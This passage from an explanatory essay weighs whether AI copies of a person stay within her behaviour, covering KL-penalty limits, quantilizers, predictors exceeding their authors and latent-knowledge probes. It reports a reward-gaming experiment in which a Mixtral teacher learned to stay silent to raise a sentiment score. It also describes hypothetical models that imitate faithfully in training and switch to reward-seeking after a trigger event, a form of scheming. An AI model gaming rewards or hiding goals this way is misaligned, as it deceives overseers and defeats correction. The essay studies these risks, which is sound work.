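Their argument begins with the fact that KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Suppose Ana never prescribes a banned drug, but her copy does so with probability 0.001. The divergence of Ana from her copy is only about 0.001, so the copy looks excellent. A new policy that also prescribes the drug with probability 0.001 can have zero divergence from the copy, but its divergence from Ana is infinite because it does something she never does. So keeping a new policy close to the copy doesn't guarantee that it stays close to Ana, even when the copy is good.

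A careful learner will give some probability to actions like these, especially in new situations. For example, a learner might weigh many programs as possible models of Ana, giving shorter programs more weight. One program acts like Ana in every situation. Another acts like her until the hospital first admits 1,000 patients in a day, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If no such day has occurred, both programs have predicted her choices equally well, so the learner can't use her record to tell which is correct, however long that record is.

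If the second program is 20 bits longer than the first, its weight is about a millionth as large. After the first such day, a model in reinforcement learning can adopt the second program's behaviour for a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. Continuing the behaviour adds almost no further penalty, because the second program predicts each further step. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with a total penalty that depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the event and the reward. The penalty doesn't depend on how safely the person acted or how long the new behaviour lasts.

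The researchers show that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Some simple events would therefore still be unprecedented even in a much larger dataset, which limits how much more data would help. The researchers compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

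### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a pretrained language model. One instance played a teacher and another a student, in a conversation limited to 256 tokens. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

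The teacher learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the scoring program scored the empty reply as neutral, at 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its allowance early to establish the silence, which then took few nats to maintain. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy less consistently. A language model that judged pairs of conversations preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat version 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat version 84.7% of the time.

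A policy within 10 nats of the original can always do something that the original does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained model was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose conversations Mixtral had learned from. In longer conversations with the same budget, the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often.

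This is good evidence that a penalty can leave room for behaviour that nobody in the training data would show, but weaker evidence for the theorem, which concerns an idealized learner that no one can build. The theory predicts that policies earning nearly the maximum reward are simple because a short program can search for them, but in the experiment silence was simple for other reasons. The training also made the teacher worse at teaching, so the result concerns the limit on conduct more than the limit on skill.

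The researchers propose to fix this by starting from the cautious learner described earlier, which asks for help when its models of the person disagree. With high probability, that learner never gives an action more probability than the person does, so a policy that stays within a given budget of the learner also stays within that budget of the person. Engineers don't yet have a practical version. The researchers accept that the penalty could limit superhuman performance, and say they have no plan for "A+ performance", only for results that are decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

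### Quantilizers

Another method of improving on the person directly limits how much more likely any action can become. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers" as a safer alternative to maximizers. It describes a maximizer that pursues profit on the stock market even if this causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the person's possible actions by how well it expects them to score. It keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of $q$ under the person's policy, and chooses among them at random in the person's own proportions. Because the kept actions originally had a total probability of $q$, each becomes $1/q$ times as likely. If $c(a)$ is the harm from action $a$, and harm is never negative, then

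$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a),$$

where $\pi$ is the person's policy and $\pi_q$ the quantilizer's. With $q$ at 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times the person's, even if the score is badly wrong about which actions are good. Ana's one-in-a-million fatal dose could become a one-in-10,000 event but no more. The quantilizer's KL divergence from her is at most $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could order the fatal dose on about 38% of shifts.

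*Explained Simply* describes an easier method that is almost as good: draw $N$ actions and take the best. This is the same as making repeated attempts and selecting one. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times its probability on a single draw. So if the hospital takes the best of 100 treatment plans and acts only on that one, expected harm again rises at most a hundredfold. According to *Explained Simply*, the most important part of Taylor's work is a theorem that we can't do better than a quantilizer if all we know about the true costs is that the person's expected cost is bounded.

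The bound also limits success. A plan that Ana would produce once in a billion attempts has at most a one-in-10-million chance of being produced when $q$ is 0.01. The bound applies to complete plans, so if the hospital quantilized ten successive decisions separately, with $q$ at 0.1 each time, a harmful sequence could become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely. If the starting policy is an inexact copy of Ana, the bound is a multiple of the copy's expected harm, which may be much greater than hers.

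### Models that outperform individual experts

General language models can now outperform specialists on some tasks. In Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong generalization, nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 found much better training methods than two human researchers had. It also helped that there were nine of them and that a server scored their attempts.

So a model that started by predicting human text can exceed individual experts, at least on a task like this one. But this doesn't refute the claim that a copy of one researcher would do no better than she does. General models learn from text by many people, so they can combine one person's knowledge of statistics with another's programming tricks. The Claude instances also weren't trying to reproduce either researcher's results, so no single person's score should have limited theirs.

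Developers of leading models also add reinforcement learning after pretraining. That would make the comparison unsuitable even if all the text had come from one researcher, because rewarding good results can train the model to use a method that she would never have used.

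## Whether the model behind the copy is more able than the person

Plain imitation, with no reward for good results, might also produce a model more able than the person it imitates. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known argument for this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A GPT is a language model that engineers first train to predict the next word of a text. Yudkowsky thinks this task can take more intelligence than even the smartest of the text's writers had, because predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it.

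### When predicting is harder than writing

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. To write a line, a person can choose 1009 and 2003, multiply them and put the answer, 2,021,027, first. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to predict the primes from it. Someone finding them by trial and error would test 168 smaller primes before reaching 1009. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, a computer could still multiply them easily, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

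Ordinary text contains milder versions of this problem. When a scientist writes up an experiment, the model has to predict a result that the scientist only had to report. The model also has a fixed number of calculation steps for each word, even in a paragraph that an author may have spent hours polishing.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. Ana makes hers without trying, but a model that predicts them has to work out which mistake she will make with which patient. He compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to play them, errors included. Guessing the errors correctly doesn't make the actress as error-prone as the person, so we can infer little about her limits from a perfect performance. The performance also doesn't prove that she is more able than her character, since a forgetful actress can play a forgetful man.

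### What it costs to compute a probability

Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to what the person actually did. If $p(a)$ is the person's probability of action $a$ and $q(a)$ is the copy's, the copy's expected loss on each choice is

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right measures how unpredictable the person is, and the model can't change it. The second is zero for an exact copy, so learning more medicine can't lower that copy's loss. Suppose Ana gives the right diagnosis with probability 0.7 and each of three wrong ones with probability 0.1. An exact copy's expected loss is 0.94. A model that is better at diagnosis, and puts 99% on the right answer and splits the rest evenly among the wrong ones, has a loss of 1.72, so training would push it back towards Ana's errors.

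Yudkowsky's argument is about how able a model may need to be to get that close to the person. Wyeth reconstructs it in terms of computation in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. A program that simulated a person, including her random variation, would produce one thing she might do each time it ran. But training requires the probability of what she actually did, which a single run doesn't reveal. The obvious way to find it is to run the program many times and count how often it produces that action, which takes many times the computation of a single run.

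For Ana's four diagnoses, a thousand runs would estimate each probability to within about three percentage points. This takes a thousand times as much computation as one run, but no more medical knowledge than Ana has. Long texts would need far more runs. To estimate the next word of a message after its first 50 words, we would use only the runs that reproduced all 50. If each word had a 50% chance of following the ones before it, only about one run in $10^{15}$ would do so. Wyeth notes that more sophisticated methods also tend to struggle with so many possibilities. A model that has to answer quickly would need a shortcut, such as inferring the writer's thoughts from her words, which could require greater ability than hers.

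The difference disappears if the person always does the same thing in the same situation. One run then gives her action, which has probability 1. This is why Wyeth wants to give the model recordings of the person's brain activity, which would let it predict her choices with more certainty. If a recording revealed which primes she had in mind, the model could predict the primes without factoring anything.

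Randomness alone doesn't make prediction take a lot of computation. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word before choosing one, so predicting its text takes no more computation than writing it. People are harder to predict because moods and plans that never appear on the page affect what they write.

How able the model becomes also depends on whether it has to predict events around the person. Wyeth added a note to his proposal saying that its biggest obstacle is making sure the model doesn't also have to predict the outside world. If engineers give the model the notes from the hospital's record and train it to predict only Ana's diagnosis, it doesn't have to predict anything about the patient. If they train it to predict whole medical charts, it also has to predict the blood test results, and it would score better by predicting them more accurately than Ana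 could.

### What the argument establishes

Yudkowsky calls it a mathematical truth that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". In the discussion of his post, a critic replied that we can't compare the difficulty of two tasks without specifying how well each must be done. A defender answered that Yudkowsky only meant that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky had retreated to the claim that being human isn't enough to solve the task.

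That narrower claim is right, but it doesn't show that greater ability must arise. A list of products, each followed by its prime factors, rewards a model for learning to factor, yet Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't manage it for primes of any significant size. A network can learn an ability only if it is large enough and the training procedure can find that ability. A copy trained from scratch on a few thousand of Ana's diagnoses seems unlikely to become a better doctor than she is in this way. A general model trained on trillions of words has far more opportunity to gain such abilities, and it will already have any it gains when engineers adapt it to Ana.

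*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, warns against confusing a system's training task with the way it works. It argues that people are also predictors at one level, since they predict what their senses will tell them next, but a person planning a holiday is doing more than predicting sensations. Similarly, we can't tell from the training task alone whether a model contains a cleverer mind than Ana's or only a collection of useful habits.

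### People and models at guessing the next word

Even small language models are better than people at predicting the next token, the task the models are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess passages from websites one token at a time, showing them the correct token after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size beat every participant. Practice helped little. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

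Part of the gap may come from the unfamiliar way tokens split up words, because it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people saw two possible next tokens and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used these answers to estimate people's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave them just as uncertain. People did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. But they could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, and some found the scoring hard to understand, so the experiment may have underestimated them.

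These results support Yudkowsky's claim that it is possible to do the task better than humans do. They also show that a model can predict text better than people and still be worse at other things, since GPT-2 wrote less coherently than people could. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to consider every plausible continuation, while a writer needs only one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' advantage may partly reflect how much general knowledge they store, and that a good predictor may still plan badly. The players were also guessing strangers' words. To test the argument on Ana, researchers would have to train a model on her record alone and then look for medical skill that she lacks.

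Better prediction doesn't always make a model's expectations more like a human reader's. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), gains in accuracy at first bring a model's probabilities closer to human data, such as how long people take to read each word. But *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes recent findings of an inverse relationship between accuracy and fit to human data, which suggests that further gains may not help. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), however, finds that larger models better match the words people choose to continue an unfinished sentence. So a larger model may get better at choosing Ana's next word while getting worse at predicting how she reads.

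### Bob's mistakes and Alice's answers

Researchers can sometimes find correct answers inside a model that gives wrong ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight pretrained models on 12 kinds of question, making 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob judges a city to be in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, so he puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south.

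The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. They trained the probes only on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. They measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen true statement higher than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in this score between probes that followed Bob's answers and probes that followed Alice's.

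In a harder test, the probe was trained on Alice's easiest questions and then had to identify the correct answers to Bob's hardest ones. It scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for following Bob and 0.87 for following Alice, and recovered 75% of the gap between the two. The correct answers were easiest to find in the middle layers of the network, while probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers instead. We would expect this pattern if the network often worked out the truth first and then adjusted its answer to fit the character.

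Some of Bob's errors require the model to work out the correct answer. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he approves of 21 + 34 = 65. To recognize this error, the model has to calculate that the correct answer is 55. On the hemisphere questions, Bob goes by longitude, and the model can copy him without knowing the latitude, but the best method still recovered 92% of the gap. On science questions, it recovered only 40%.

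The experiment shows that a model can reproduce one character's mistakes while still representing better answers internally. But Mallen and colleagues had also trained the model on the correct answers, under Alice's name, so the experiment doesn't show that imitating Bob would create them. A hospital that fine-tuned a model only on Ana's diagnoses would not give it a separate set of correct answers. That model might keep what it learned in pretraining, but the experiment didn't test this.

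Later work has looked for other kinds of hidden knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers could recover the word by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona within the model to reveal such knowledge, instead of building a separate program to decode it. A model's outputs can leave out something it contains, though in the first study the researchers had trained the secret into the model themselves.

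### Whether hidden ability would show

Models sometimes use information that the character they are playing lacks. Xiao Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether characters use facts they couldn't have perceived. Each of 480 scenes had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, which allowed Zhang to correct for lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used speech they couldn't hear 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, even though most of the models could correctly state what the character perceived.

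Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, although combining changes to the input raised the rate in two of them from near zero to 13 and 21 points. Giving the model only what the character could observe solved the problem. The hospital can likewise withhold a page of notes, but it can't withhold medical knowledge already in the model's parameters.

Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation is probably safe, though they accept that an imitator might contain a capable subroutine. Their case depends on the difference between leaking a fact and taking over. Yudkowsky has argued that a model which can simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that it needs only the kind of planning people do, which is "a bit lazy" and far from optimal. They add that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict a manager, a model might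 work out which emails would get a factory to build computers, but the factory won't build them unless someone sends the emails.

Yudkowsky also argues that good prediction may require a part of the model that decides what to think about, and that this part might try to seize more computers to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. The simplest account of its situation therefore ends when the calculation does, and gives it no reason to consider the world outside.

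Cohen and Hutter also answer the AI researcher David Krueger, who suggested that "do this as well as possible" may be a simpler rule to learn than "do this as a human would". They reply that a model has to fit the whole record, and that even painstaking human work looks nothing like an optimal planner's. This is a good reply to the fear that a copy of Ana would take over the world to be sure of a diagnosis, but a weaker reply to the concern that the copy might be modestly more skilled than she is. Where Ana is always right, her record fits "give the correct diagnosis" just as well as "give Ana's diagnosis", and a pretrained model could follow the first rule for a disease she never recorded.

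In the most troubling case, part of the model has its own goal and imitates the person faithfully during training only so that it can act differently later. Cohen and Hutter point out that the network must then also contain a part that computes what the person would do. The scheming part adds nothing except the decision to use that result, so training should tend to replace it with something more useful. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive and that some network designs complicate it.

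Hubinger trusts good imitation much less. If a model trained on a man called Bob behaves like him, Hubinger thinks it probably has some goal other than imitating Bob that happened to produce similar behaviour. He thinks such a model may not even be safe to train. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) similarly warn that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, it could do anything in unfamiliar situations. They are more hopeful about models whose goal really is to predict, and they think engineers have a better chance of instilling that goal than a more complicated one.

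The two sides disagree mainly about whether a model that imitates well in training will keep doing so in new situations. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced imitator to do so. But Ana's record is consistent with both a model that will always act like her and one that will stop on the first day the hospital admits 1,000 patients. Wyeth says that Cohen and colleagues are more pessimistic about this in a follow-up paper. Cohen and Hutter are right that ability alone doesn't give a model a dangerous goal or a way to act on one. Their replies do much less to show that the copy would keep acting like Ana on that day, and Hubinger's warning doesn't establish that it would do anything terrible.

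If a copy stays close to its training data, people can forecast its behaviour even when it has skills they lack. *When can a mimic surprise you?* gives the example of a reader who can't write books but knows how often she enjoys each genre. If a model imitates the books she has read well enough, she can predict how often she will enjoy the model's books. This result concerns idealized learners with enough data, an amount the essay doesn't specify. It also warns that predictions can fail once engineers train the model to achieve effects in the world. For example, a model rewarded for persuading readers might learn to argue only for obvious claims, such as that the sky is blue.

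### Asking for more than a human would write

A prompt can also change whom the model imitates. Suppose a model trained on many people's writing receives a prompt that begins "Report by Ana" and then describes a breakthrough no doctor has ever made. The model has to infer who would write such a report, and Ana may no longer be the most plausible author.

Suppose the model initially gives a probability of one in a thousand that an advanced AI wrote a report in Ana's name. A very good report might come from one human attempt in 100 and one AI attempt in ten. The probability that an AI wrote it is then about 1%. If the breakthrough would come from only one human attempt in a million, the probability rises to

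$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.1}{0.001 \times 0.1 + 0.999 \times 0.000001} \approx 99\%.$$

The model would now mostly be predicting what an AI would write, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that this AI might be malicious. The answer is no longer limited to what a human author could write, although the model's own ability still limits it. Training on more AI-written text makes the problem worse by raising the initial probability that the author is an AI.

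For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues propose using such models only for human-level and slightly superhuman work. They hope careful prompts can safely bring out abilities above a typical human's, up to the most that any conceivable person or group could achieve. Beyond that, they consider prompting alone unsafe. They suggest working through a list of increasingly demanding requests and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since asking for more would add risk without adding ability.

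Their upper limit is much higher than any one person's. A model that stayed within that limit could still write far better reports than Ana, so the proposal gives no reason to expect a copy of her to stop at her level. It does suggest that a hospital that wants answers from a copy of Ana should ask for things Ana might plausibly have written.

### When the person is the problem

A copy could stay within Ana's abilities, act exactly as she would and still be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on the claim that very few people with total control over humanity would accept its extinction. That claim allows for exceptions, so it matters whom the engineers choose to copy. Nobody has ever held that kind of power, so there is no record of what a particular person would do with it.

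A commenter on Wyeth's proposal describes meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to care about nobody else, and argues that a flawless copy of such a man would be a dangerous AI. Wyeth replies that he wants emulations of many people, so that the others could band together against the bad ones, as people do now. Another commenter suspects that power might corrupt even carefully chosen candidates.

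A decent person might also become unsafe in the copy's situation. Wyeth thinks that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original, and that running one 10,000 times faster than its surroundings might drive it insane. Even in good conditions, an emulation that keeps learning would tend to drift from its original, and at 100 times normal speed it would live through ten years in about five weeks. Wyeth doesn't think such changes are necessarily bad, because people usually approve of how their own values have developed, but a commenter can imagine a future self whose values would horrify him.

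A model with fixed parameters wouldn't drift in this way, but it would keep the faults Ana had when the engineers trained it. Suppose she would make a certain reckless decision once in a 40-year career. Five hundred copies of her running day and night would put in 2,190 working years every year, so they would make that decision about once a week.
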